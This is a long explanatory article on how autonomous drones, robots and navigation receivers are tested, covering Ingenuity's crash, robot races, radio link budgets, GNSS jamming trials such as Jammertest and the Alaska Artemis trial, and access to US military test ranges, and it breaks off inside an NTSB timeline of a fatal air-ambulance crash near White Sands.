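NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the Flight 70 terrain as the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground the helicopter had flown over. SpaceNews reports that the navigation system began to have trouble there and triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter landed at five times the sideways speed its designers had allowed for, apparently without damage. Its last flight was meant to help controllers locate it.

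Ingenuity's only response to a serious fault was an emergency landing, because it could not hover safely without a good estimate of its motion. It also needed that estimate to land gently, so a poor estimate over the ripples forced it into a dangerous landing.

Some details remain uncertain. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said several scenarios fit the data and steep slopes may have contributed. The blades might also have broken just before the landing because of fatigue that built up over time or hidden damage from Flight 71.

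NASA had tested the helicopter thoroughly for the mission it planned, but could not reproduce all the Martian flight conditions in one physical test. In the chamber, the air had the right density, but a tether that offset Earth's stronger gravity limited sideways movement to half a metre. To test navigation over real ground, the team put the sensors on an ordinary six-rotor drone and flew it outdoors. They combined the conditions only in simulation, where all 247 flights over varied terrain ended within the landing limits.

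These tests supported the claim that Ingenuity could make five flights over flat, pebbly ground, and it did. It then flew far outside several of its design limits without harm. According to a NASA JPL seminar, by its sixteenth flight it had flown 625 metres in one trip, against a design range of 300 metres, and for 170 seconds, against a design limit of 90 seconds. Exceeding those limits gave no assurance that it could fly over bare sand, because spare battery capacity and thrust do not help a camera when the ground has no features to track.

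Ingenuity's crash is better evidence about autonomy than the drones' overheating in the Mojave. Ingenuity flew itself because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. It crashed after its estimate of its own motion failed, though people had chosen its route, including the flight over the ripples.

A proposed successor would use different software. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a method that does not assume flat ground. That should reduce errors over slopes, but the method still needs visible features.

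### Races over open ground

Ingenuity was one machine on one mission. Repeated public races can show how a technology changes over time, because many teams attempt a similar task.

In March 2004, the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The vehicles had to follow a list of GPS coordinates without human help, and none finished the 229-kilometre route. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled about 12 kilometres before it left the track on a tight bend and got stuck on an embankment.

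In October 2005, five vehicles completed a different desert route of 212 kilometres, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won. Its laser scanners identified safe ground nearby, and its software learned the colour of that ground and looked for it further ahead in camera images. The software kept relearning the colour as the surface and light changed. The two routes had different bends and slopes, so comparing the races gives only an inexact measure of progress, but the change of route alone is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

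Beijing has since held two half-marathons for humanoid robots, the first in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started that race and six finished, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. Bloomberg had reported only four finishers in an early article, *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). Yan (2026) recounts in *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* that most of the robots could hardly move independently and had operators guiding them throughout.

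| Race | Distance | Entrants | Finishers | Winning time | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2004 | 229 km | 15 | 0 | None | All autonomous |
| DARPA, 2005 | 212 km | 23 | 5 | 6 h 54 min | All autonomous |
| Beijing, 2025 | 21.1 km | 21 | 6 | 2 h 40 min 42 s | Operators guided most robots |
| Beijing, 2026 | 21.1 km | Over 100 | 47 | 50 min 26 s | About 38 per cent autonomous |

The 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, needed three battery changes and fell once, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025). That is about one interruption every 5.3 kilometres, not counting guidance from its operators.

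A year later, the winner was Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, which was more than three times as fast. It steered itself and beat the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but had a remote operator. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) reports that the rules multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. This raised that robot's time to nearly 58 minutes.

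The share of robots that finished the race improved less than their speed. Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?* puts the share at just over 45 per cent in 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. With only 21 starters in the first race, chance could account for the difference. The finishers also included remotely controlled robots, so 45 per cent is not the success rate of autonomous robots.

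Much of the gain in speed came from hardware. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) quotes the roboticist Alan Fern, who credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and says that many of the 2025 robots broke. Lightning had liquid cooling. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), an engineer at another robot maker says that long races heat the hip joints in particular.

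The 2026 course was harder than a hall floor, with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and both hard and soft surfaces. But the robots had a map of it, and the organisers had held a full rehearsal a week earlier, as Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes. Some robots also used satellite positioning and LiDAR, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), whereas Ingenuity relied largely on a camera. Li (2026) reports that the rules let people intervene with autonomous robots in only four situations. Even so, a Lightning robot hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright.

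Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, dismissed the race as a publicity stunt because the robots did not have to find their way or run safely among people. Fern accepts that the self-steering robots were autonomous, but only for that task. He would learn more from putting one in "a brand-new location", such as a crowded market, and seeing whether it could get through without hitting anyone.

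## Radio clutter, blocked signals and jamming

A ridge that disturbs the wind can also cut a drone off from its operator, as happened to some of the drones at Fort Irwin. People often run together four different reasons why a radio signal fails:

- **Distance:** the signal spreads out and weakens as it travels.
- **Blocking:** a hill or building stands in its way.
- **Clutter and interference:** reflections and other people's transmissions mask or distort it.
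- **Jamming:** somebody transmits deliberately to drown it out.

Testers have to find out why a drone has lost its signal, because one that has flown too far has to come back, while one behind a hill may only need to climb.

### The link budget

A radio link works if the wanted signal is strong enough compared with everything else the receiver picks up:

signal ratio = received power / (noise + interference)

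Noise is the random electrical background present in any receiver, even when nobody else is transmitting. Distance and blocking reduce the received signal power, which is the top of the fraction, while jamming and other transmissions add interference to the noise on the bottom.

Engineers work out the ratio with a link budget, which adds up the gains and losses in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 20 dB is a factor of 100. Powers are in dBm, or decibels relative to a thousandth of a watt. This example is for a drone's control link at 2.4 GHz, a band that Wi-Fi also uses:

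| | 1 km, open ground | 10 km, open ground | 10 km, behind a ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitted power (0.1 watts) | 20 dBm | 20 dBm | 20 dBm |
| Gain from both antennas | +4 dB | +4 dB | +4 dB |
| Loss from distance | −100 dB | −120 dB | −120 dB |
| Loss from the ridge | 0 | 0 | −20 dB |
| Received power | −76 dBm | −96 dBm | −116 dBm |
| Noise in the receiver | −106 dBm | −106 dBm | −106 dBm |
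| Signal ratio | 30 dB | 10 dB | −10 dB |

If the radio needs a ratio of 10 dB, its range over open ground is exactly 10 kilometres. Behind the ridge, the signal at that distance is 20 dB too weak, so the drone has to come closer. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so a drone at a tenth of the distance receives 100 times the power, or 20 dB more. A 20 dB loss from the ridge therefore cuts the range tenfold, from 10 kilometres to 1.

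Even a low ridge can weaken the signal considerably, though some still reaches the far side because radio waves bend slightly over the crest. The standard formula for a sharp edge gives a loss of about 20 dB at this frequency for a crest that rises 9 metres above the straight line between the antennas, halfway along a one-kilometre path. If the drone climbed 18 metres, the line would just touch the crest and the loss would fall to about 6 dB.

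The tenfold rule overstates the loss of range for machines close to the ground. Reflection off the ground makes received power fall roughly with the fourth power of distance, so a 20 dB loss cuts their range by a factor of about three. However, their range over open ground is shorter to begin with.

If a log records only "link lost", testers cannot tell whether the cause was distance, an obstacle, accidental interference or deliberate jamming. If it records signal and noise separately, a weak signal with normal noise suggests distance or an obstacle, and testers can usually tell which from a terrain map. High noise suggests another transmitter, but doesn't show whether the interference is deliberate. In a planned trial, testers can check whether their own jammer is the cause by switching it off.

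### Reflections and crowded bands

A signal can reach a drone directly and also by bouncing off a cliff or a metal roof. If the reflected copy travels half a wavelength further, about 6 centimetres at 2.4 GHz, its peaks coincide with the troughs of the direct wave. If the reflected wave is 90 per cent as high as the direct one, only a tenth of the height remains and the power drops by a factor of 100, the same loss the ridge caused. A few centimetres away, the two copies may reinforce each other. A moving drone passes through such a dead spot in moments, but a drone that lands in one may stay cut off.

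Other transmitters can do as much harm as reflections. If an operator is a kilometre from the receiver and someone else uses an equally powerful radio on the same channel 100 metres from it, the unwanted signal is 100 times stronger than the wanted one.

Clutter also affects radar, which detects objects by their echoes. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. A hillside can return a far stronger echo than the aircraft in front of it. Radars usually separate the two by their motion, since a moving object changes the frequency of its echo:

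frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar × radar frequency / speed of light

An aircraft approaching a 10 GHz radar at 100 metres per second shifts the frequency of the echo by about 6,700 hertz. The body of a hovering helicopter produces no shift, and neither does a hill, so a radar that discards stationary echoes may miss the helicopter. The helicopter's spinning rotor does produce a shift, as does a ventilation fan.

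### Why satellite navigation is easy to lose

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a receiver on the ground gets roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts from each. That is less than a thousandth of what the control link in the example receives at the limit of its range, and less than a hundredth of the noise in that link's receiver. A navigation receiver can find the signal only by matching it against a known pattern and averaging over many repetitions, which leaves little room for extra interference. Gerrard, Solend and colleagues (2026), who organise a Norwegian interference trial, explain in *Jammertest* that regulators are extremely strict about other uses of these frequencies because the received power is so low.

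Terrain can also block or delay satellite signals. A receiver needs at least four satellites, three to fix its position and one to correct its clock, and a steep valley may hide all but two or three. A signal that reaches the receiver only by bouncing off a cliff arrives late, and a delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance.

In spoofing, someone transmits false navigation signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position or time. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) also lists a natural cause of signal disruption, space weather. It cites reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. The stated operating conditions for a machine that works in such waters should include interference.

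### From a lost signal to a missed goal

Suppose an autonomous fixed-wing drone has to fly 15 kilometres at 25 metres per second to photograph a bridge. Shortly after take-off, it loses satellite navigation.

When the drone loses its satellite position, its filter has no satellite measurement to compare with its prediction, so it relies on the prediction alone, which it calculates from airspeed and compass heading.

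If the software's wind estimate is off by 2 metres per second, its position estimate drifts by 1.2 kilometres over the ten-minute flight. A heading error of 2 degrees adds about 500 metres of sideways error. A downward-facing camera can limit the drift if the ground has features to track.

When a drone loses its position or control link, its software may continue, circle, climb, land or turn for home. Flying home requires knowing the drone's position, which it may have lost. Climbing can restore a control link blocked by a ridge, but it also gives the drone a clear line to distant transmitters, which can make interference worse. The best response depends on the cause of the loss, which the software may not be able to identify.

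From 120 metres up, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip 240 metres wide. The bridge is outside that strip, so it never appears in the pictures. Testers who see only the end of the flight could easily blame the recognition software for the missed goal, even though it may be working perfectly.

A false position can be worse than none, because the software may not start its fallback. TechSpot (2026) reports that a rescue helicopter and a small plane flew over the Norwegian island of Andøya in 2024 while tracking screens showed them making turns they never made. Both aircraft had pilots who could look out of the window, but an autonomous aircraft that relied on the same receiver would have steered by the false track. In another demonstration there, the test site's position on a map display drifted into the Norwegian Sea over about 40 minutes. A filter that rejects sudden jumps may accept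 an error that grows this slowly.

Some receivers can warn of interference while they continue to report a position. In a 2025 field trial of its own product, the Swiss receiver maker u-blox found that one model never lost navigation completely when jamming covered part of the band. The company advises users to be cautious about any position that comes with a warning. For an autonomous machine, that could mean giving the satellite position less weight in the filter instead of trusting or discarding it.

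### Cabled tests and absorbing chambers

In a cabled test, engineers remove the antennas and connect the transmitter to the receiver with a cable. An attenuator in the cable absorbs a chosen share of the power, and each additional 20 dB of attenuation weakens the signal as much as a tenfold increase in distance would in free space. The engineers can find the power at which the link fails, then add a known interfering signal and measure again. Because they can repeat these measurements almost exactly, a cabled test is a good way to compare two receivers or two versions of the same software, although it shows nothing about the antennas.

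A radio-absorbing chamber, like the one QinetiQ is to build at Boscombe Down, puts the antennas and airframe back into the test. Engineers can turn the drone to find the directions in which its battery or body blocks the signal. They can also switch on its motors and computer to measure the interference from each. If the drone's own electronics raise the noise by 6 dB, they halve its range in free space. Outdoors, other transmissions could hide this fault.

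Both methods are precise because they leave out reflections and crowded bands. A drone might pass a chamber test at every angle and then lose its link beside a metal warehouse. Engineers can add artificial reflections and extra transmitters, but only the ones they think of. Gerrard and colleagues write that the laboratory is sometimes "too clean, too synthetic", or too small for a flying helicopter or a moving car.

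Testers can bring field conditions indoors by replaying recordings. ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service* describes a two-year project, begun in September 2026, to record real interference at the Norwegian trial, because well-documented recordings are hard to obtain. But a recording captures only what an antenna received along one path, so if the drone under test turns away during the replay, the signals will not change as they would outdoors.

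### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army's Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun of the early 1980s, passed most of its controlled tests and then failed in the field. It had a crew of three, so it was not autonomous, but a computer aimed it by radar and had to distinguish the target from other echoes. Its failure is weaker evidence about clutter than popular accounts suggest.

The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reports in *Sergeant York* (1986) that the gun met 141 of 163 specifications in controlled tests that ended in May 1985. The Pentagon's test office judged it ineffective based on operational tests that ended a month later. The Army judged it more favourably overall but conceded that it was ineffective against hovering helicopters. The Secretary of Defense cancelled it that August, after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* puts the cost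 at $1.8 billion over ten years.

Some warning signs had appeared in the controlled tests. The 86 per cent pass rate gives every specification equal weight, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including those in target detection and resistance to certain countermeasures. The maker's warranty covered the specifications only in controlled conditions, so it did not cover poor results in the operational test.

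Connor (1984), also of the GAO, had told senators a year earlier that the gun fired successfully in benign conditions but did less well at longer distances against electronic countermeasures, such as jamming. The effect of distance makes physical sense because a radar signal travels to the target and back, while a jamming signal from the target travels only one way. The echo therefore weakens faster than the jamming as the target moves away.

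The GAO found problems with the search and tracking radars but did not trace them to clutter. *DIVAD Wasn’t a ‘Cure All,’ After All*, a retrospective article from Defense Media Network, does attribute radar problems to clutter. It reports that the radar, which came from the F-16 fighter, was not suited to ground clutter, and that in one test the gun locked onto a latrine fan instead of a target drone. The fan's moving blades make the story physically plausible, but the article is a secondary source. The GAO attributed some of the losses to helicopters attacking from beyond the gun's range, where even a radar free of clutter would not have helped.

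Critics accused the Army of making the targets too easy to find. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) alleges that targets in one test carried radar amplifiers. An echo 16 times as strong doubles the distance at which a radar can detect the target. Testers can have a good reason to strengthen a small target drone's echo, which is weaker than a full-sized aircraft's, but they should match the echo of the real aircraft.

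### The Alaska trial

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested drones under jamming in Alaska for a project named Artemis. According to the unit's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025), the project sought cheap one-way attack drones with ranges of 50 to 300 kilometres or more. The drones had to work without satellite navigation and with poor radio links. The office chose four companies from 165 proposals.

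Two of the four companies flew their drones in Alaska. AeroVironment brought the Red Dragon, which takes off from a rail, and Dragoon brought the Sender, which takes off vertically. The other two companies had Ukrainian partners, who were flying their drones in the war in Ukraine. C4ISRNET reports that five companies brought drones and radios to a range near Fort Wainwright for four days. For most of them, this was their systems' first flight outside a laboratory.

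During baseline flights on the first day, the jamming had less effect than the organisers wanted. The soldiers doing it, from the 11th Airborne Division, were using equipment that was in large part more than 20 years old. The Army had bought that older equipment to counter threats in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it was poorly suited to disrupting the drones' control links. By the end of the second day, the soldiers had therefore switched to jamming satellite navigation, with somewhat better results.

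Albon reports that on that second day, the Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. The Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both drones improved over the four days and by the end had struck closer to their targets.

Soldiers were jamming the drones when they failed, but jamming may not have been the only cause. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, said it was too early for a diagnosis because jamming and software bugs interact. C4ISRNET attributes some of the trouble to jamming and some to immature technology. The Red Dragon's navigation system was not supposed to depend on satellites. If it did not, jamming satellite navigation should not by itself have stopped the drone from finding its target. A fault in switching to its other sensors, a lost control link or an error in recognising the target could each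 have caused the same crash.

To separate these causes, testers would need to fly the same version of the software on the same route several times, with the jammer on and off in random order. They would also need logs of the drone's estimated position, its true position and what its camera recognised. The trial's organisers instead wanted to see whether companies could fix a failure overnight. The companies were changing their drones while the soldiers were learning to use their jammers more effectively, so the improvement over four days does not measure either change on its own.

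Because the jammers were old, a successful flight would have revealed little about how a drone would cope with modern jamming. Failure against old jammers is a worse sign than failure against modern ones, at least if the jamming caused it. Neither report from the range states how much an operator was controlling either drone when it crashed, so the crashes cannot confidently be blamed on the autonomy software.

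In July 2025, no branch of the armed forces was yet willing to take over Artemis. By then, one of the Ukrainian partners had met its test requirements, and a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory. In October, Auterion (2025), a US software company with a Ukrainian partner, said in its own announcement that government evaluators had approved its drone after flights in Ukraine, some without satellite navigation. Its drone was a different design from the two in Alaska, so its approval does not explain why they failed.

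The US Army then bought one of the drone models that had struggled. DefenseScoop's *Army buys Red Dragon long-range attack drones* (2026) reports that the Army awarded a contract worth more than $17 million on 12 March 2026. AeroVironment advertises that the Red Dragon can carry out missions "without reliance on continuous operator input or satellite navigation". DefenseScoop notes that it is unclear how much of that autonomy the Pentagon would allow in combat. The purchase is not a test result and does not show whether AeroVironment found the cause of the crash.

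The division and the Defense Innovation Unit worked together again in Alaska later in 2025, this time mainly on detecting drones by their radio signals. Roth (2025), in *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*, mentions that soldiers saw the cold affect battery life but gives no figures.

### Jammertest

Since 2022, Norwegian public agencies have spent a week each year disrupting satellite navigation around Bleik, a village on Andøya, so that others can test their equipment. The event, called Jammertest, followed a pilot in 2021. Mountains to the east shield the mainland from the interference, and the nearest land to the west is an island about 1,000 kilometres away. The organisers received 365 applications for 2025.

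According to the event's briefing, Jammertest (2024), the organisers create the interference and participants run whatever tests they like in it. A public catalogue describes the possible tests, and a plan gives the time and place of each transmission. A local FM radio station announces when each one starts and stops. Afterwards, the organisers give participants a log of what they transmitted, including departures from the plan. The national mapping and metrology agencies supply accurate positions and times for comparison.

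These records give Jammertest some of the internal validity of a laboratory. Participants can use them to compare a receiver's error just before, during and after a transmission, with the same antenna and the same view of the sky. Weather and reflections still vary, but they are unlikely to change exactly when a jammer starts.

Jammertest's interference is deliberately extreme, so the event gives little idea of how often equipment fails in ordinary use. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* quotes Tomas Levin, the head of Jammertest, as wanting every receiver to be "knocked out at some point during the campaign". Yet Gerrard and colleagues hope that makers will advertise that a product has survived Jammertest. A buyer should ask which transmissions it survived and how large its errors were, just as with a claim to meet MIL-STD-810.

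Outsiders also cannot calculate an overall failure rate. According to Gerrard and colleagues, the organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their findings. Companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. The organisers estimate the benefit of the event at 40 to 60 times its cost, but they count the time and money that participants spend as the benefit, which shows how much participants value the event rather than how much more robust their equipment becomes.

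The latest Jammertest ran from 14 to 18 September 2026, according to u-blox's *Jammertest 2026 Norway*. GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials* lists four test areas, one of them a working airport. The organisers' paper describes the other three as a main area for powerful transmitters, an area for small jamming devices and a route for vehicles. Much of the equipment tested is receivers rather than whole autonomous machines, so most results concern sensing and do not show what a drone's software would do after losing its position.

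ESA's *Jammertest* (2026) describes the agency's largest test programme there so far. On 16 September, five of Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast a new encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers at Bleik used it to calculate their positions. This was the first position fix in real conditions with a planned service that will let receivers check whether a signal is genuine. The test showed that the method can work, but two hours with five satellites cannot establish how reliably it will detect false signals. In early results, receivers also picked up signals from two experimental low-orbit satellites during interference.

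ESA also brought back two prototype monitoring stations for a European system that supports satellite navigation. It had first tested the receivers in the field at Jammertest in 2025 and had since upgraded them. A return visit is most informative if the organisers repeat the old transmissions exactly, because engineers can then attribute a smaller error to the upgrade. But the organisers also have to add new kinds of interference as the threats change, and a receiver that does better on the old tests may still fail the new ones.

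## What large military test ranges provide

Jammertest uses part of the Norwegian coast as a test site for one week a year. A company that wants to jam its own drone at any other time, or fly it for hours out of an operator's sight, will usually need a military test range.

### Space, instruments and staff

A large range provides space for a machine to malfunction. Suppose a four-propeller drone flying at 25 metres per second stops obeying commands with 30 minutes of battery left. It could come down anywhere within 45 kilometres, an area of about 6,400 square kilometres. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico covers about 8,300 square kilometres but is only about 65 kilometres wide, so this 90-kilometre-wide circle would not fit inside it.

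The drone needs far less room if a safety officer can switch off its motors remotely. It would fall from a height of 120 metres in about 5 seconds and land at most 125 metres further on. If the officer takes 5 seconds to react, the drone would travel up to 250 metres in total.

Reserved airspace keeps other aircraft away. At Camp Grayling in Michigan, it extends up to 23,000 feet (7,000 metres), according to The Ticker's *New Test Range Designation For Camp Grayling*. Outside a military base, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires a waiver to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. C4ISRNET reports that some requirements are looser on bases because the airspace is already closed to other aircraft.

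Large military test ranges have radars, tracking cameras and radio receivers that measure a machine's true path over many kilometres, though less precisely than the cameras in a motion-capture hall. These instruments matter most in jamming trials, because a satellite-navigation logger on the drone may fail together with the drone's own receiver. Only an outside measurement can then show how far off course the drone went.

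Ranges also have long weather records, so a team that books Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for July can expect afternoons above 40 °C, though it cannot control the wind. No single range has every climate. U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Army TEC Update 2019* (2019) lists separate centres for cold and tropical conditions as well as the desert ranges.

### Five ranges and a training centre

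| Site | Land (km²) | Climate | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands, New Mexico | 8,300 | High desert with hot summers and cold winter nights | Missiles, jamming of satellite navigation |
| Yuma, Arizona | 3,400 | Low desert, among the hottest places in the US | Artillery, parachutes, drones and defences against them |
| Dugway, Utah | 3,200 | High desert with hot summers and snow in winter | Chemical and biological defence, long-range weapons, drones |
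| Edwards, California | 1,250 | Mojave Desert, hot and dry with clear skies | Aircraft, including small drones |
| Tan-Tan, Morocco | Not in the US Army's announcement | Desert near the Atlantic coast | Long-range weapons, drones, radio interference |

All five are in deserts, so tests there don't show how a machine would perform in a wet forest. They are also far from large cities, which affects radio tests. Jamming there disturbs few people, but the sites also have few of the phones, Wi-Fi networks and metal buildings that a delivery drone would encounter in a city, so testers who want these have to bring them. Camp Grayling has more varied weather and ground, including forest and snowy winters, but is smaller. Michigan DMVA (2026), the state's military department, puts it at nearly 200,000 acres (800 square kilometres), while Brewer (2026), in *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns,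 hunters fear impact on area*, gives 148,000 acres (600 square kilometres).

People remotely control some of the aircraft flown at these ranges. The U.S. Army's *ATEC* describes a Gray Eagle drone that took off from Dugway while a pilot in an Apache helicopter at a test centre in Alabama controlled it, marked a target with a laser and fired a missile. That flight demonstrated a long-distance control link. Autonomy plays a larger part in a recurring event for small drones at Edwards. The event's aims include autonomous flight and swarming (Edwards Air Force Base, 2026).

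Fort Irwin, where the Bolt-M overheated, is a training centre for large units to practise fighting an opposing force. Its instruments mainly help soldiers review the battle afterwards. Developers can learn a lot there, but they have to bring their own sensors to find out which component got too hot.

### Old jammers

In 2021 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a study of military test ranges. C4ISRNET quotes the study's finding that "most tests are run against old threat systems", because the ranges lacked newer systems that software can reconfigure.

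An old jammer covers only the frequencies and signal types that its hardware allows, while a software-defined jammer can change both quickly. A drone may therefore escape an old jammer by moving its control link to another frequency but still be jammed by a software-defined one, which can follow the link.

The shortage was still evident in the 2025 Alaska trial, where most of the soldiers' jammers were old. Defense One (2026) reported in April that two recent counter-drone exercises, in Indiana and Germany, had left out electronic jamming and mostly tried cheaper ways to bring drones down. It also reported that planners usually do not make full use of data from earlier tests, so one team may repeat another's mistakes.

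In June 2026, Army secretary Dan Driscoll said the Army would look into adding jamming to some of its ranges, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* (2026). Camp Grayling then scheduled trials meant to imitate radio conditions in Ukraine, but the Army's announcement does not describe the jammers. The plans address the weakness that the National Academies found, but do not show that the ranges now have modern equipment.

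### Permission to jam

Jamming signals travel beyond the airspace that a range can close to aircraft. An airliner at 10,000 metres is in the line of sight of transmitters about 400 kilometres away. At that distance, a 100-watt jammer that radiates equally in all directions delivers more than 1,000 times the power of a navigation satellite's signal. Jamming can also disrupt mobile phones.

Organisers of a jamming trial in the United States need several approvals. According to C4ISRNET, the Department of Defense, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission each have rules on tests that interfere with GPS or communications. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) explains that the armed forces coordinate GPS tests with the FAA and the Coast Guard's Navigation Center, after which pilots receive warnings. In *GPS Interference Testing at White Sands Missile Range,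 NM* (2026), the FAA promises pilots at least 72 hours' notice of tests there.

Many ranges also lack the equipment for such trials. In the summer of 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit began looking for a site for the trial it held in Alaska in June 2025. It chose Alaska because few people live near the range and nearly 21 hours of daylight allowed long test days. Will Ryan, who manages the unit's autonomy projects, asked whether the rules need to apply as strictly there as near New York City. That summer the unit set up a group to look for new sites and simpler procedures.

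Before the reforms of 2026, even companies with permission to test often waited 12 to 18 months for a place, chiefly at White Sands, according to Breaking Defense's *Army opens ranges in US, Morocco to speed interceptor testing, development* (2026). A developer who updates software every week would release 52 to 78 versions in that time, so the version in the application would be obsolete by the time of the test.

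Companies' low priority was apparently part of the reason. According to Developments Today's *The Army is trying to make its most valuable proving grounds easier*, which draws on another outlet's reporting, the Army ranked requests from one to five and placed industry fifth. Major General Patrick Gaydon, who heads the Army's test command, said the Army had since removed some of the internal barriers.

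### Testing in Ukraine

Some American companies have avoided the queue by taking their drones to Ukraine, where they can fly them against current Russian jamming and ask operators what they need. Trent Emeneker of the Defense Innovation Unit settled on Alaska, but Ukraine had been his first choice. He told C4ISRNET there was "no better place in the world to test".

Testing in Ukraine is practical mainly for well-funded companies. Chris Bonzagni, a former manager at the unit who now helps drone makers test there, said the logistics shut out smaller start-ups. He has a business interest in describing the trip as difficult, but it does require staff, transport and contacts in a country at war. He suggested that the Department of Defense could create a process for sending companies there. The US military has long been wary of formal involvement, and Emeneker's team concluded that it could not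 get approval for an official trial. A company that goes on its own also lacks most of the safety staff and tracking instruments that a range provides.

### The opening of Army ranges in 2026

On 7 August 2026 the Army opened four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco to private companies. The American sites are Dugway, Camp Grayling, Camp Shelby in Mississippi and West Cibola, a newly opened part of Yuma (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). Companies do not need a government contract. They apply through a website, and an Army employee helps each one find a place and a date.

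Driscoll promised access to a range within 30 days of a request. DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026) quotes him as offering either a domestic range or one abroad, so the Army could keep the promise by offering Morocco to a company that asked for Utah. The Army doesn't guarantee a particular place or date because the ranges have limited capacity.

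The list also leaves out White Sands, the range with the longest reported queue. The listed sites can relieve that queue only if companies can run their tests there instead, and the sites differ in what they accept. West Cibola takes only drones and counter-drone systems for now, according to Sampson's *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026), while Dugway can also host long-range weapons.

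Companies have to fund their own development and travel. Driscoll told reporters he did not want to attract companies whose products were not ready, and that the aim was to meet pent-up demand. This favours businesses with investors. A university team with a promising controller but no travel budget gains less, although it may benefit most from finding faults early.

In the first reported test, on 6 August, a start-up called Covenant Industries launched a missile in Morocco with less than two weeks' notice. The booking website opened the next day, so the test does not show that the new system works. Covenant had already fired the missile during the Army's Mojave exercise in July.

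Camp Grayling was due to hold its first trial with degraded signals in the week of 13 September, and the Army expected to repeat it every quarter. By early December no results seemed to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many drones took part, how many failed, or how much the drones did without an operator. Even a count of flights with the jammer on and off would help.

Seventeen companies were due at Camp Grayling for further tests in November (Nissen, 2026, *Military drone testing in Northern Michigan impacting firearm season for deer hunting*). The Air Force was working with the Army to open its own ranges to approved companies (Seck, 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*). On 28 October the Army added two sites that it calls "permissive" (Harper, 2026, *Army designates 2 additional ‘permissive’ sites for commercial vendors*), both in Indiana (Brest, 2026,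 *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana*).

Adding test sites shortens the wait but does not by itself make tests more informative. Gaydon describes the purpose as "fly, fail, fix, fly", which is developmental testing. A company that has flown at Dugway has had a chance to find faults, but flying there does not mean it has passed an Army evaluation, so buyers should not treat a range booking as certification.

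### What neighbours pay

A range can burden people who live nearby. For the November tests, the military closed part of Camp Grayling from the 7th to the 22nd, including the first day of firearm deer season. Brewer describes a family that had camped there for that day since 1930 and could not in 2026. Dozens of hunters use the area each year, and local officials and businesses worried about lost trade. Others expect the range to bring drone companies and jobs. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

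Jamming can affect people much further away. In late October 2026, Lisa Dyer, who directs an industry group called the GPS Innovation Alliance, warned that military tests were disrupting civilian life. Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, reports her account of incidents in an aviation safety database. In some, the authorities had not issued a warning before a test, while in others they had, but pilots still had so much trouble that they hoped controllers would get the jamming stopped. Such reports show that these failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

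Dyer also cited a fatal crash near White Sands on 14 May 2026. An air ambulance with two pilots and two nurses on board was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso, in New Mexico, to collect a patient. All four died. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US agency that investigates air accidents, gives this sequence in local time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell |
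| 23:58 | Records of its position broadcasts, normally 2 to 3 seconds apart, thin out to about one a minute |
| 00:00 | The crew tells the controller that it has lost GPS |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The broadcasts return to their normal rate |
| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso and gets clearance to approach by eye |
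| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming, and the broadcasts thin out again |
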